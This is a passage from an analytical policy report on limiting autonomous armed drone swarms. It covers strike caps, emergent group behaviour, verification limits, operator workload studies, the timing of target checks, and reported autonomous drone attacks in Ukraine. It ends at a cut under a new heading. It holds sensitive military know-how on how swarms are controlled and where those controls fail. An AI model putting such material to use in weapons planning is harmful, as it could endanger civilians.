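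The wording of a cap also matters when a swarm splits. If coordination is what makes a group of drones a swarm, two groups that can no longer communicate with each other are arguably two swarms. A limit of "ten engagements per swarm" might then allow each group ten. A cap per launch or per operation doesn't change when the drones lose contact.

Even a cap on the whole operation can fail when swarms take off one after another. Suppose the cap is ten strikes, and the first swarm takes off with permission for all ten, reports four and goes silent. If the commander assumes that the other six permissions are unused and gives six to a second swarm, the two swarms can make sixteen strikes in total. The same problem can arise when a single swarm splits in two.

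The commander can prevent this by keeping a ledger on the ground. If the operation has ten permissions, the commander might give six to the first swarm and hold back four for the second. Neither swarm needs to know what the other has done, and the total stays within ten even if both lose contact. When drones return with their munitions, the commander can reissue their permissions. Several commanders can share one limit in the same way if their headquarters first divides the permissions among them.

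A strike count works only if everyone agrees which launches to include. Verbruggen points out that most arms control treaties focus on individual weapons, whereas the harm from swarms is indirect and collective. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. By extension, a rule could assign one total to the software, covering every swarm it directs, although a force that runs several separate systems would then have several totals.

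If the cap applied to each attack, commanders would have a reason to define attacks narrowly, since dividing an operation into four attacks would give them four caps. Article 36's *Human control and autonomous weapons* warns of the opposite risk, that attacks will be defined too broadly. Requiring both a fresh human judgement and a cap for each attack would make both options less attractive, because four attacks would require four judgements and a single attack would get only one cap.

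## Are limits enough when the swarm's behaviour is emergent?

Suppose the cap works and the swarm never makes an eleventh strike, because each drone uses only a permission it already holds. The commander then knows the maximum number of strikes, but not where the drones will gather, which vehicles they will choose or how people on the ground will react to them. When coordination is emergent, much of this depends on how the drones respond to one another and is not specified in the software.

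### From unit rules to group behaviour

Engineers can check that each drone follows its own rules, but Verbruggen points out that this doesn't verify the swarm as a whole. Models used to prove something about the whole group often fail in practice because real units act at slightly different times, behave partly at random and lack information about the rest of the swarm. Programmers therefore rely heavily on trial and error, making small changes and running the swarm again until it behaves as they want.

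Verbruggen thought that research might eventually solve the verification problem. In 2020 Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how individual rules lead to group behaviour. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) still calls understanding and regulating this process a central challenge.

Even very simple robots can be hard to predict as a group. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, used eight small wheeled robots, each with a sensor that detected only whether another robot was straight ahead. Four numbers controlled the whole swarm: a forward speed and a turning speed for when the sensor detected a robot, and another pair for when it didn't. The researchers searched for group behaviours in simulation rather than trying to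 work them out from the numbers, using software that favoured sets of numbers whose results looked unlike earlier ones. Half of the 60 sets the searches returned produced no recognisable group behaviour. The others made the robots cluster, spread out or follow one another in a circle.

Adding a safety rule to each unit can also change what the group does. Taylor and Nowzari (2019) compared four collision-avoidance algorithms in *The impact of catastrophic collisions and collision avoidance on a swarming behavior* and showed that avoiding collisions can interfere with the behaviour the designers want. Getting the swarm to do both took a lot of tuning. An operator limit could have a similar side effect. For example, if every drone turns back at the edge of a no-strike zone, the drones may bunch along that edge, close to the building the zone protects. Engineers therefore need to test the swarm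 with its limits switched on.

According to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, some experts think emergent behaviour is unpredictable in principle, while others think people can predict certain simple patterns but will find the details harder. Those details matter for a weapon. A commander may correctly predict that forty drones will spread out over a depot without knowing which of them will be near an apartment block when a truck passes it.

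Commanders can make a swarm more predictable by giving up some emergence, for instance by putting one leader in charge. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli suggest that speed and resilience may matter most in an attack on air defences, while predictability may matter more than speed against soft targets.

### Why testing leaves gaps

The number of situations to test grows much faster than the number of drones, a problem engineers call state-space explosion. If each of N drones can be in any of q states, the swarm can be in q^N combinations. If each drone is doing one of five tasks, ten drones have about 9.8 million combinations and forty have about 9 × 10^27. A computer that checked a million combinations per second would take about ten seconds for ten drones and nearly 300 trillion years for forty.

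They can shorten the list by ignoring differences that don't matter. If the forty drones are interchangeable and only the number on each task counts, there are just 135,751 combinations. But a drone's position, its battery charge and the last message it received may all affect what it does next, and each of these multiplies the total.

Testing a sample of the combinations helps only if similar starting points lead to similar results. Hälterlein reports that the same simulated scenario can end very differently depending on the swarm's initial state, because small local changes can have large effects on the group. This also makes faults hard to fix, because an engineer who sees the swarm do something dangerous may be unable to recreate the conditions that caused it.

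Simulators also leave out things that matter in the field. In the default simulator that Mattson and colleagues tried, robots slid past one another and along walls without friction. It produced 18 controllers with a recognisable group behaviour, of which four worked on real robots at the first attempt and one more within three attempts. Two behaviours, circling the middle of the group in a loose crowd and following the walls, never worked because they depended on sliding and the real robots got stuck.

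The researchers then measured the friction and set the simulator to match. They also lowered the robots' speed limit from 20 cm per second to 9 so that the sensors could keep up. Of 30 controllers found with the improved simulator, 20 worked at the first attempt and 27 within three. That is a large improvement, but the tests used eight robots in a walled arena less than two metres long, and the researchers counted a success when the group formed the right pattern, whatever path each robot took. A weapon also has to work at the first attempt, and its path determines whom it endangers.

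Outdoor tests remain rare in published research. Verbruggen wrote in 2019 that the few outdoor demonstrations used simplified surroundings or smaller swarms. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 recent conference papers on swarms and multi-robot systems and found that only 8% included any outdoor experiment and only 1% used more than three drones outdoors. Armed forces may have done more without publishing it. Hälterlein notes that current wars serve as "living labs" for swarm technology, and that Israeli forces used a swarm to search for targets and relay information in May 2021. Combat can show whether a swarm is useful to the force that owns it, but it doesn't provide repeated trials under known conditions.

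### Guaranteeing one property at a time

Newer research mostly tries to guarantee particular properties of a swarm instead of predicting everything it will do. Phillips and colleagues did this for collision avoidance, with eight drones flying outdoors. Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, and broadcast the box to the others. If a drone detected that its box overlapped another's, it braked and hovered.

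The radio network lost about 40% of these messages. The team's simulator had not reproduced these losses because it assumed ideal communications. To make up for them, the researchers allowed time for repeated broadcasts. If each message has a 40% chance of being lost, the chance that at least one of five gets through is 1 − 0.4^5, or about 99%. The researchers tested the system by having a ground station order all the drones to the same point. The drones detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before they would have happened.

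This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, but even if the 140 attempts were independent, a record with no failures is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. The 99% figure also assumes that messages are lost independently, whereas jamming could block all five messages. Collisions are also convenient to check for, because two drones can compare their boxes without knowing anything about the rest of the swarm, and hovering is a safe response. Checking whether a truck is a lawful target would require information that drones cannot get by exchanging positions.

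Mathematicians can also set limits on the swarm as a whole. Gao, Pascual and colleagues (2026), in *Banach Control Barrier Functions for Large-Scale Swarm Control*, describe a very large swarm as a density, like a cloud, which avoids listing the state of every unit. Let ρ(x) be the share of the swarm per unit of area at point x, let O be a region to avoid, and let ε be the largest share of the swarm that may be inside it. The remaining margin is:

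H = ε − ∫_O ρ(x) dx

The limit holds as long as H is not negative. The swarm's controller must also satisfy:

dH/dt ≥ −α(H)

Here α is an increasing function that equals zero when H does. The closer the swarm gets to its limit, the more slowly it may use up the remaining margin, and once the margin reaches zero, the swarm can't go past the limit. Gao and colleagues prove that a swarm that starts within the limit and follows this rule stays within it. They apply the same method to crowding and to the spacing between units.

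The proof assumes that each unit can move immediately at any commanded velocity, which may not be true of a real swarm. The version that units can compute from local information matches the full solution only as their number approaches infinity, and the researchers tested the method only in simulation. The limit is also statistical, so with ε at 5%, a swarm of forty may have an average of two drones inside the region. That could be acceptable for a crowded flight path but not for armed drones over a hospital.

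Real swarms also change size as drones crash or join. *Distributed Predictive Control Barrier Functions* (Ohnemus, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a safety layer for groups whose membership changes, tested in simulation and on a platoon of miniature race cars. If a car's arrival or departure temporarily pushes the group outside its safety limits, the layer brings it back. This suits a limit on spacing, because vehicles that are too close can move apart, but not a cap on strikes, because a strike over the cap can't be undone.

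A change in numbers may also affect how well a safety rule works. *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* (2026) compares six rules for keeping robots apart within the same controller, and notes that how well a rule prevents collisions probably depends on the swarm's density. A swarm that passes its tests with forty drones may therefore not pass them once enemy defences have reduced it to fifteen.

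### Limits on units and payload

Ekelhof and Persi Paoli expect strict limits on the military use of swarms whose emergent behaviour nobody can verify. Limits on units and payload still work for these swarms because they are physical, so they apply whether the drones spread out, form a ring or do something nobody has seen before.

Hälterlein argues that neither a human supervisor nor pre-programming can eliminate the risk that a swarm with emergent behaviour attacks something it shouldn't. Physical caps can't eliminate that risk either, but they limit the damage without requiring anyone to predict how the swarm will behave, so they are the natural starting point for a swarm that engineers don't fully understand.

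A cap on units reduces the number of interactions to predict. Forty drones form 780 pairs that might affect each other, while ten form only 45. But a group of ten may behave in ways that a group of forty doesn't, so engineers still have to test it at that size. A cap on units also doesn't control where the drones strike, and ten converging on one building can do more harm there than forty spread across a depot.

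### Limits on engagements

A cap on engagements limits how many strikes the swarm makes but not what it hits. Suppose each strike has a 10% chance of hitting a wrong target. The errors might be independent, as when smoke briefly blocks one drone's camera, or shared, as when unusual light misleads every drone on one mission in ten. If they are independent, a swarm that uses its full cap of K engagements has a 1 − 0.9^K chance of hitting at least one wrong target.

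| | Ten engagements | Forty engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Expected wrong strikes, in both cases | 1 | 4 |
| Independent errors: chance of at least one | 65% | 98.5% |
| Independent errors: chance that every strike is wrong | 1 in 10 billion | Practically zero |
| Shared error: chance that every strike is wrong | 10% | 10% |
| Shared error: wrong strikes if it happens | 10 | 40 |

The expected number of wrong strikes is the same whether the errors are independent or shared, so a commander can't tell from an average error rate which kind to expect. A lower cap makes an error-free mission more likely if the errors are independent, but if they are shared, it reduces the damage without changing the 10% chance of a disaster.

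Shared errors are also much easier to miss in testing. Suppose engineers run three test missions with forty simulated strikes each. If each strike has an independent one-in-ten chance of error, the chance of seeing no errors in 120 strikes is about three in a million. If instead a single condition causes the whole swarm to err on one mission in ten, there is a 73% chance that all three missions show no errors. The engineers would need 29 missions for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, and those missions would have to include the conditions that cause it.

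A commander can reduce the harm from a shared error by releasing the permissions in stages. The swarm could make one strike, then receive the other nine permissions only after an operator confirms that the target was right. If the operator recognises the error, the swarm makes one wrong strike instead of ten. Staged release requires a working link and a clear view of the result. It does much less against independent errors, because one correct strike doesn't make the next more likely to be correct.

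### Limits on tasks

Task limits are the weakest of the four, because permitted tasks can combine to produce an effect that nobody authorised. Suppose thirty unarmed drones are allowed to search a village, and ten armed drones are allowed to strike vehicles in a neighbouring field if they match a military profile. The unarmed drones fly low to get a better view. Frightened residents get into their trucks and leave by the only open road, which crosses the field. Every drone has kept to its task, but the search has driven people into the strike area.

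The commander couldn't have prevented this by removing "herd people" from the list of permitted tasks, because it was never on the list. The effect is plausible, since Mattson and colleagues include shepherding among the behaviours that other researchers have designed swarms to produce.

Checking each drone separately would miss violations that arise only from the drones' combined behaviour. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) studied such violations in simulated surveillance swarms whose planning software used large language models. In one of its four scenarios, each aircraft had permission to enter a zone, but together they exceeded the number allowed inside. Monitors on the individual aircraft detected no violations in any scenario. A monitor that combined reports from the whole swarm detected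 them when all the reports arrived.

When reports went missing, an ordinary central monitor gave nine false all-clears across the four scenarios. The researchers' own system gave none, because it detected the gaps and returned "unknown". They got the same result in simulations with four to 100 aircraft. For an armed swarm, the sensible response to "unknown" would be to withhold further strikes.

A mission-level monitor still catches only the violations its rules cover, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a new kind could escape it. They also assume that every aircraft reports truthfully. In the village, the monitor would need a rule about civilian movement and sensors that could measure it. It would also have to warn the armed drones before the trucks reached the field, because detecting a violation after a strike would be too late to protect the people in the trucks.

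Another approach is to flag unusual behaviour, but this requires someone to define normal behaviour. *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) observes that fixed rules for normal motion may be hard to write when a swarm's behaviour is learned or emergent. In a swarm deployed across an area, for instance, each robot's movement depends on the area and on the other robots' positions.

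Limits on area and time can protect the residents better than a longer list of forbidden tasks. The commander could keep the search area well away from the strike area, or prohibit strikes until some time after the scouts have left. Either limit would reduce the danger without anyone having to foresee exactly how the residents would react, but the commander would still have to realise that searching and striking might interact.

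### When two swarms meet

A swarm may also react to another swarm. Such encounters are likely, because armed forces are researching swarms as a defence against other swarms. Verbruggen considers emergent behaviour even more problematic in these encounters. If each drone can perform any one of five tasks, two swarms of ten drones have about 95 trillion possible combinations of tasks. Neither side can properly test how the two swarms interact, because neither has the other's software.

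Two cautious rules can produce an escalation that neither commander ordered. Suppose each side's swarm keeps twice as many drones near a border as it detects on the other side. If one drone strays close to the border, the other side responds with two. The first side then raises its number to four, the second to eight, the first to sixteen and the second to thirty-two. If each swarm has forty drones, the build-up ends only when both sides have sent all forty.

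Here too, physical caps work without any prediction, since neither side can send more than forty drones. If each side has also capped its swarm at ten engagements, the two can make at most twenty strikes between them. But a commander who expects to meet an uncapped swarm has a reason to set a higher cap, and a higher cap gives less protection if the encounter begins by accident.

Hälterlein cites concerns that interactions within and between swarms make unpredictable events more likely, which raises the risk of escalation. Unarmed swarms can cause escalation too. Verbruggen warns that an opponent probably can't tell whether a swarm is armed or only gathering information, and might treat an accidental intrusion into its airspace as an attack. A cap on strikes won't reassure an opponent who can't see the cap, so it is more useful to set an area limit that keeps the swarm well back from the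 border and makes such an intrusion less likely.

### A rule against changing mission parameters

The December 2025 draft from the UN talks would have kept an autonomous weapon from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention. Such a rule would protect the caps. If the commander set limits of ten engagements, one hour and one depot, the swarm couldn't raise the number of engagements, extend the time or add a second depot on its own.

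Operator limits would do less to control emergent behaviour, which can change while every parameter stays the same. In Couzin's model, animal groups can travel together or turn in a ring under the same rules. A weapon swarm might similarly switch from spreading across a depot to crowding around its gate, and it would still be within those limits even if the crowding put many more people at risk.

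A broad reading of the rule would cause the opposite problem. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* describes swarms that squeeze into a line to pass through a narrow corridor and then return to their original formation. If the spacing between drones counts as a mission parameter, the swarm might need human approval at each end of the corridor. The word "significantly" leaves room to exclude such adjustments, but engineers can't tell from it which changes matter.

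A clearer rule would name the parameters the swarm may never change, such as its caps, area, time window and target types, and leave spacing and routes to the software. It could also cover emergent behaviour by requiring the drones to stop striking when conditions move outside the range engineers have tested. Some of those conditions, such as the share of messages that gets through, are easy to measure. If the network in the collision tests had lost 70% of messages, five broadcasts would have given an 83% chance of contact instead of 99%. A drone can estimate the share that gets through from the messages it receives, and could hold its fire without waiting for an order.

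## How many units can one person oversee?

If caps are meant to keep people in control, it seems natural to cap units at the number of drones one person can oversee. Civil aviation already has such a cap. US rules for small drones bar one person from flying more than one at a time without a waiver, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering and drone operations. Swarms are meant to let one person oversee many drones, so a military cap would have to be higher. Experiments have suggested limits from two to about a hundred drones, depending mostly on what the person has to do with each one.

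### One commander and a hundred robots

The highest figure comes from OFFSET, a programme in which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA tested swarms at US Army urban training sites. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers "Yes!" The researchers studied the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, where two people took turns commanding small aerial drones and ground robots. They recorded twelve shifts, four of them entirely simulated. On the main days the swarm had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, and the team often added simulated ones.

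The swarm had to search a mock town for intelligence, then find and secure a "high-value target". Printed tags stood for hostile fighters, non-combatants, explosive devices and clues. The robots read the tags with cameras and "neutralised" hostile ones over Bluetooth. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset showing a model of the town and gave orders, such as surveying a building. Software could then choose suitable vehicles, which planned their own routes.

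To measure workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds an algorithm turned these readings into a score, and the researchers counted a score of 60 or more as overload. Of the 12,181 usable scores, 377 (about 3%) were in overload.

Some stretches were worse than that average. On 16 November, with official visitors watching, the commander sent out 74 different real vehicles in 35 minutes, and 16% of the scores were in overload. The longest unbroken spell of overload, four minutes and fifteen seconds, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the team was restarting with only thirty simulated vehicles, so the number of vehicles was clearly not the main problem. One commander also recalled feeling "red lined" when every vehicle had to be picked by hand because the software's choices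 weren't trustworthy. For a weapon swarm, the long spells matter more than the average, because a two-minute attack could fall entirely inside one.

The scores are rough. An eye tracker wouldn't fit with the headset, so the researchers estimated visual workload with a model of one person supervising one aircraft. Stress raises heart rate, which probably made some scores too high. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week, so other operators might cope less well.

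"One person" also understates the staffing, because other team members swapped batteries, watched for safety and ran the software that passed on orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), by a team in the same programme, lists five roles, including an engineer who looked after the swarm's health. The hundred robots also weren't all active at once. On 16 November the commander deployed 103 different vehicles, some simulated, and hostile tags quickly put many out of action.

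The biggest gap for weapons policy is that nobody had to judge a lethal strike. The software read from a tag whether the tag represented a fighter or a civilian, so the commander never had to work that out from a blurred image. The commanders had no live video, which had been of little use outdoors in earlier exercises because the pictures were poor and the links unreliable. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would add to the workload, and that error-prone recognition software might too. They measured the commanders' workload but not their ability to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. In an Oregon State University announcement, Adams, speaking about delivery drones, calls the work a first step and not "a final solution that shows everything is OK".

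### Why other studies find smaller numbers

An older series of experiments shows how much the number of units one person can oversee depends on the task. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016), Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues report testing experienced military drone operators in a simulated control room. Five of them first monitored the technical health of five aircraft with a paper checklist, and found it exhausting within an hour. Once software flagged abnormal readings and a single icon showed each aircraft's condition, they could supervise about fifteen. When the researchers added graphs for tracing faults, the operators found the source of each fault faster but could handle only ten aircraft.

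Watching camera feeds was much harder than monitoring engines, which operators of similar experience could do for fifteen aircraft. In a second set of tests, ten operators tracked a vehicle better with two linked aircraft than with one. They then had to use three aircraft to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Each scenario lasted four minutes, and seven of the ten operators gave up before the end.

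Newer displays have not removed the limit. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots used a headset to view a three-dimensional model of a building site and supervised up to fifteen simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers tested what the pilots knew about the mission and its safety. The pilots kept track of five to ten drones, but with more they mostly waited for alerts and reacted to them. An operator who works that way depends on software alerts to notice problems, and an attack on the wrong vehicle may not trigger one.

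Engineers call the number of robots one person can handle "fan-out". The simplest formula for it is the time a robot stays usefully busy after an instruction, divided by the time the instruction takes. If a drone works for five minutes on each thirty-second instruction, one person can keep ten drones busy. A better autopilot that works for ten minutes raises the number to twenty, with no change in the operator. If a treaty fixed the number of drones per operator, that limit would therefore reflect what today's software can do.

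The number of units one person can oversee also depends on what the operator was doing a moment earlier. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports two online studies with 34 people. In each seven-second clip, a flock of coloured drones crossed a map and one vanished. Participants named its colour and rated their workload from one to seven. The first study used 4 to 20 drones and changed the number by at most two between clips, while the second used 8 to 24 and made larger jumps.

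Compared with when the number of drones stayed the same, participants tended to report equal or higher workload after a small decrease, and equal or lower workload after a small increase. With jumps of eight drones this pattern faded, but accuracy fell whenever the number went up. A commander whose swarm loses two drones may therefore feel no immediate relief, and one whose swarm suddenly merges with another may start missing things. The effects of small changes were modest, and participants only watched the drones without directing them, so the results can't determine what a cap should be. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to define one manageable swarm size for every task.

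### When intervening makes control worse

Most robots do worse the longer their operator ignores them. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018), a survey, uses the term "neglect tolerance" for how well a robot keeps working while nobody attends to it. A swarm can instead do better if its operator leaves it alone to settle after each command, which researchers call "neglect benevolence".

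An early experiment in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) shows how this happens. Twenty-one people steered forty simulated robots around an open field to find forty hidden targets. Each robot misread every new heading by a random amount, then corrected itself by repeatedly averaging its heading with its neighbours'. Averaging n independent errors shrinks the typical error by a factor of √n, so if all forty robots could average together, the swarm's heading would be about six times more accurate than a single robot's. A new heading command removes that gain, because all forty robots misread it afresh.

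In one condition, the researchers delayed every message by ten seconds in each direction. Participants then waited to see what a command did before sending another, and gave about 18 commands on average instead of 28. The waiting helped the swarm hold together, raising its score on a measure of how well connected the robots were from 0.084 to 0.111. But participants also found fewer targets, about 17 instead of 20, because they saw an out-of-date picture of the swarm. When the screen predicted where the robots would be once a command took effect, participants found about 19 targets and the swarm stayed just as well connected.

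A rule that measured control by counting interventions would therefore reward the wrong behaviour. But the operator has no reason to wait for the swarm to settle before ordering it to cease fire, because each drone can obey that order without first coordinating with its neighbours.

Knowing when to give other orders is difficult. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that the effect exists for a class of mathematical models of swarms and gave a method for calculating the best moment to intervene. They suggest that software could do this for operators, who have limited ability to judge the moment themselves. That would help with steering but leave the operator relying on the machine for advice about when to correct it.

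### How well people read a swarm

To supervise a swarm, an operator has to understand what it is doing now and predict how it will respond to a command. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) treats these as separate skills and describes both as very challenging. In the paper's experiment, people learned to time their commands close to the best moment, and did better when the display showed more clearly how close the robots were to agreement. Operators can evidently learn how a particular swarm behaves. It is less clear whether they could predict the behaviour of a swarm they had never seen in that terrain, or one that had just lost half its drones.

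In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (2025), Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues asked 31 people to guide twenty simulated robots towards a target while marking dangerous areas on a tablet. They paused the task at intervals to ask participants what was happening. Performance depended on both how well participants noticed the swarm's current state and how well they predicted its next one. With practice, participants brought the robots closer to the target, but their awareness of the situation stayed about the same. Good training results may therefore show that an operator has mastered the controls, but not that the operator understands the swarm any better.

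What the operator sees also depends on the software. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), Longo points out that the data on a display has already been filtered, combined and ranked before anyone looks at it. This processing makes it possible for one person to follow a hundred drones. But if the software has misidentified a bus as a troop carrier, the operator will see a troop carrier, however clear the display is. Longo also warns that operators may keep formal responsibility after losing any practical chance to interrupt.

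### Steering a swarm and checking its targets

Better interfaces help people steer larger groups because one command can serve any number of drones. An order to search the north side of a depot takes about as long to give to forty drones as to ten. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) calls for commands that stay the same when robots join or drop out. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people used a helper robot, much like a sheepdog, to move a swarm they couldn't command directly. They performed better and had less workload when they could choose ready-made manoeuvres than when they drove the helper by hand.

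Checking targets doesn't scale this way. If a person has to decide whether each truck is military and whether civilians are nearby, ten trucks need ten decisions. Software can shorten each check by bringing up the right image sooner or pointing out a crowd, but the total time still grows with every target.

People check targets less well when they also have to steer. In another of Porat and colleagues' tests, one person drove a ground robot along a border fence while a second looked for hazards. The observer missed 2% of the hazards and took three seconds on average to identify the rest. When one person did both jobs, they missed 5% and took nine seconds. Only a handful of people took part, but the result suggests that the person who checks a swarm's targets should not also steer it.

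### A time budget for checking targets

Suppose a swarm finds ten possible targets in an attack that lasts two minutes, and a person needs thirty seconds to check each one. The checks take five minutes in total, so one person can finish only four before the attack ends. In general, if p people share the work, the attack lasts T seconds and each check takes t seconds, then:

targets checked ≤ p × T / t

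With ten targets and a two-minute attack, the result depends heavily on the time per check:

| Time per check | Targets one person can check | People needed for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 12 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 4 | 3 |
| 60 seconds | 2 | 5 |
| 120 seconds | 1 | 10 |

The thirty seconds is an illustration, because none of these experiments timed decisions about whether a strike would be lawful, and the nine seconds it took to spot a hazard on a fence is a poor substitute. The formula doesn't include the number of drones. Ten drones or forty could produce the same ten targets, and the person would need the same five minutes.

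Adding operators helps, but they have to coordinate. In a study by Porat and colleagues, three operators sharing three aircraft missed fewer vehicles than one operator handling all three, but 25% of the team's reports were of vehicles someone had already reported, compared with 8% for the single operator. In an armed swarm, two operators might each approve a strike on the same truck.

The operator could instead check all ten targets before the attack begins. The first check would then be four and a half minutes old when the last one is finished, and six and a half minutes old when the attack ends. That delay may be acceptable for a radar on a hilltop, but not for a truck, because the truck could drive away and a school bus could take its place.

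The budget also has to cover targets that the operator rejects. If only one candidate in four is lawful, ten strikes require about forty checks, which take one person twenty minutes. Candidates also arrive at irregular intervals. If they arrive at random and each check takes exactly thirty seconds, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of fifteen seconds at one arrival per minute. At 1.8 arrivals per minute, still below the theoretical maximum of two that one person can check, the average wait over a long mission is more than two minutes. An operator facing that queue will be tempted to check faster.

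### A cap on units or on engagements per minute

The time budget gives a rough ceiling on the number of searching drones, but only for a particular place. If each drone reports a possible target every ten minutes, twenty drones produce two a minute, the most that one person can check at thirty seconds each. In a busy town, where each drone might report one every two and a half minutes, five drones would reach that limit. So human capacity doesn't justify any single cap on units. The better reason for a cap, as noted earlier, is that it physically limits the damage when other controls fail.

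A cap on engagements per minute has better support, provided that a person checks each target. The cap should be set for each person doing the checking, and well below the theoretical maximum so that a queue doesn't build up. It also has to limit how many requests the software shows that person, since rejected targets take time too. If each check takes thirty seconds, one request a minute would be a reasonable starting point. The actual number would have to come from tests that measure how quickly and accurately trained people judge realistic images, including civilian ones.

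If nobody checks individual targets, the strike rate can't be based on checking time, but a slower rate still gives a supervisor time to notice a mistake and stop the swarm. In Porat and colleagues' health-monitoring tests, operators took about three minutes to notice that an aircraft had left its route, but five seconds once the software alerted them. A swarm that strikes every ten seconds would make about eighteen strikes in three minutes. To leave time to stop the swarm, the strike rate would have to allow for the supervisor's reaction time and the time a stop order takes to reach the drones.

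The usual limits on number and duration don't control the pace. A swarm allowed ten engagements in one hour could make all ten within a few seconds. An operator could spread them out by giving each of the ten single-use permissions its own six-minute slot. Each drone would need only its permission and an accurate clock, so the schedule would hold even if jamming cut every link. Two strikes might still fall close together on either side of a boundary between slots, and a permission would lapse if no target appeared in time. A defensive swarm facing sixty drones at once couldn't work under such a schedule, and an operator who took thirty seconds to check each target would be too slow to help. In that case, people would have to make their judgement before launch.

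## Do armed forces keep to limits, and can outsiders check?

A judgement made before launch protects people only if the crew loads the limits the commander chose and the drones keep to them. Evidence from combat is scarce, and most of it comes from one side in a war or from the weapons' makers. In the cases with the most public detail, forces limited the area or the type of target, but no account mentions a cap on engagements.

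### The test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 New Scientist disclosed a Ukrainian test from about two years earlier. *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the Oxford Internet Institute's notice of the article, describes the drones as set to destroy anything in a given area. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) identifies the magazine's source as Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. Ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar with no link to an operator and searched for targets by themselves. Human-piloted drones later inspected the area and found that the attack had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

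Kokhanovskyy's statements are the only evidence for the deaths, as UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* points out. Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The published accounts say this much about the seven kinds of limit:

| Limit | What the accounts say |
|---|---|
| Units | Ten drones |
| Targets attacked | No cap mentioned |
| Task types | Search and strike |
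| Payload | Not disclosed |
| Duration | About ten minutes in one phase of the flight; time allowed for attacks not disclosed |
| Area | A set radius, size not disclosed |
| Target type | Apparently none: "Everything it sees will be killed" |

Accounts differ on what happened during the ten minutes. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the drones flew three to five kilometres in that time before they began to search. Wilkins's *Autonomous Robots Confirmed to Have Killed Human Soldiers* describes a single quadcopter that circled for ten minutes before attacking.

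The area limit was almost the only restriction on the attack. The target profile covered "everything" inside the radius, so a medic or a soldier trying to surrender there had no more protection than a tank crew. A commander could defend such an order only if they knew that nobody in the area was protected by law, and it is unclear from the accounts what the Ukrainian unit knew.

They don't show whether the drones stayed inside the area either. The piloted drones went to the target zone, so they could easily have missed a strike elsewhere. They found at most a few targets for ten drones. The other drones may have hit the same truck, crashed or been shot down.

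It is also unclear whether this was a swarm. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) and Castellanos-Jankiewicz both call it one, but neither describes the drones exchanging information or dividing up targets. They may have been ten drones released together but hunting separately, in which case the test provides no evidence on whether a swarm can share a limit.

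Ukraine's defence ministry bars fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify targets in the final stage, although UNITED24 Media adds that the country has no official policy on autonomous weapons. If that rule was in force in 2024, the test either broke it or had an exemption. According to dev.ua, Kokhanovskyy says existing restrictions have kept the project from advancing since then. That suggests a national rule can hold back a weapon that its maker believes works. But officials at the press event said the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies, so the restraint may not last.

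### Other uses in combat

The Russian drone sent against propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had tighter instructions. Its operators had directed it to one petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). But a destination is a weaker control than a limit on the area where a drone may attack. Nothing published shows whether the software would have blocked an attack on a propane tank two streets away.

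The drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the *New York Times* investigation into the attack. The drones therefore can't have coordinated by radio in flight and were probably not a swarm. Russia launched them in waves, so even a strict cap on each group would not have limited the whole attack.

The Israeli swarm that searched for targets and relayed information in Gaza in May 2021 is a better example. Limiting a swarm to those tasks keeps the decision to strike outside it, though people may still strike the wrong place if its reports are misleading.

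In September 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Ukrainian units were also attacking with drones that coordinated through software from the company Swarmer. The units usually flew three drones, which decided among themselves when each would strike, but people still decided whether to use force. One person can follow three drones, so this is little evidence about whether people could control a swarm of forty.

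### What pushes forces to loosen limits

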